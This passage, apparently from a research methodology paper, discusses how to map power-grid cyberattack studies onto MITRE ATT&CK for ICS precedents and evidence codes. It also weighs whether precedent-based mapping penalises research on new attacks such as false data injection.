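The first two rows describe the same behaviour in the same words, and MITRE's only example in both is the Maroochy Water Breach, which did not involve a power grid. The third row combines the examples for both sub-techniques and counts Maroochy once. Its four grid examples are the 2015 and 2022 attacks and the malware Industroyer and Industroyer2, all of which MITRE lists as examples of sending commands. The step therefore gains four grid precedents without any new attack, and none of them shows an attacker falsifying a measurement.

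The fourth row doesn't depend on the restructuring. MITRE's grid example for that row is Industroyer's false relay status, which is a real precedent for misleading operators but a weak one for stealthy false data injection. A coder who records both the message and its effect should say which one the precedent supports.

Converting every code to one version and reading each example before counting it is safer than coding only the tactic. Coding only the tactic would avoid the version problem, but it would lose the distinction that matters most here, between false readings and unauthorized commands, because MITRE places both under the same two tactics.

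### Does mapping penalise new attacks?

Researchers who study future threats could object to this mapping. They try to find attacks before anyone uses them, and a catalogue of past behaviour will always make such work look unrealistic. A paper published in November 2015 about an attacker who takes over operators' workstations and opens breakers would have had no precedent, because no cyberattack was then known to have caused a power outage. Attackers did this in Ukraine the following month.

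This is a good argument against using precedents as a score, but a much weaker one against the evidence codes, which record whether the researchers showed that a step was feasible. Presekal and colleagues mention the Aurora experiment, in which malicious commands destroyed a 2 MW generator. No attack in the comparison set has done that, but the destructive step still counts as "demonstrated on equipment". Phishing has many precedents, but if a paper starts with an infected office computer, its break-in step is still coded "assumed".

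The objection still has some force, for two reasons. First, a researcher can get the code "argued" by citing an incident, which is easier for a familiar attack than for a new one. The coder should therefore note the kind of argument and accept a technical reason as readily as a precedent. Second, the first researchers to study an attack have fewer tools. Liu and colleagues published their theorem in 2009, and Sen and colleagues built their simulation of a whole intrusion 15 years later. Better simulators probably explain part of the difference between their shares of assumed steps.

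According to Mc Cabe and Houmb, MITRE's EMB3D, a threat model for the small computers inside industrial equipment, includes proofs of concept and theoretical research as well as observed attacks. They also suggest using honeypots, decoy systems that record what intruders do. One existing honeypot simulates a water tank and has demonstrated how an intruder could manipulate the physical process. A similar decoy with a realistic grid model could show whether intruders try to falsify measurements, though it would attract only those who took it for a real target.

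The evidence codes can't measure how useful a paper is for anticipating attacks. A paper that assumes most of the intrusion may still give defenders years of warning. Those assumptions are a weakness only if the paper claims that the attack is practical today.

### What the limits leave standing

Findings about what a paper demonstrates are the most reliable. All three papers coded in full assume that the attacker can get in, and this finding doesn't depend on incident reports, missing campaigns or changes to technique names. Coders may still disagree about individual steps, but they can resolve this by rereading the paper.

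Findings that real attackers have used a method are also reliable, because one well-documented case is enough to establish them. For example, attackers used default passwords at Polish wind and solar farms and sent unauthorized commands to Ukrainian substations. Further reports are unlikely to overturn these findings, and defenders can act on them without knowing how common either method is.

Percentages from the comparison set are not reliable estimates of how often attackers use a technique, and the set cannot show that attackers never do something. The absence of calculated false measurements from the set justifies asking researchers for evidence that such an attack is feasible, but it does not justify a grid company's decision to stop checking its measurements.
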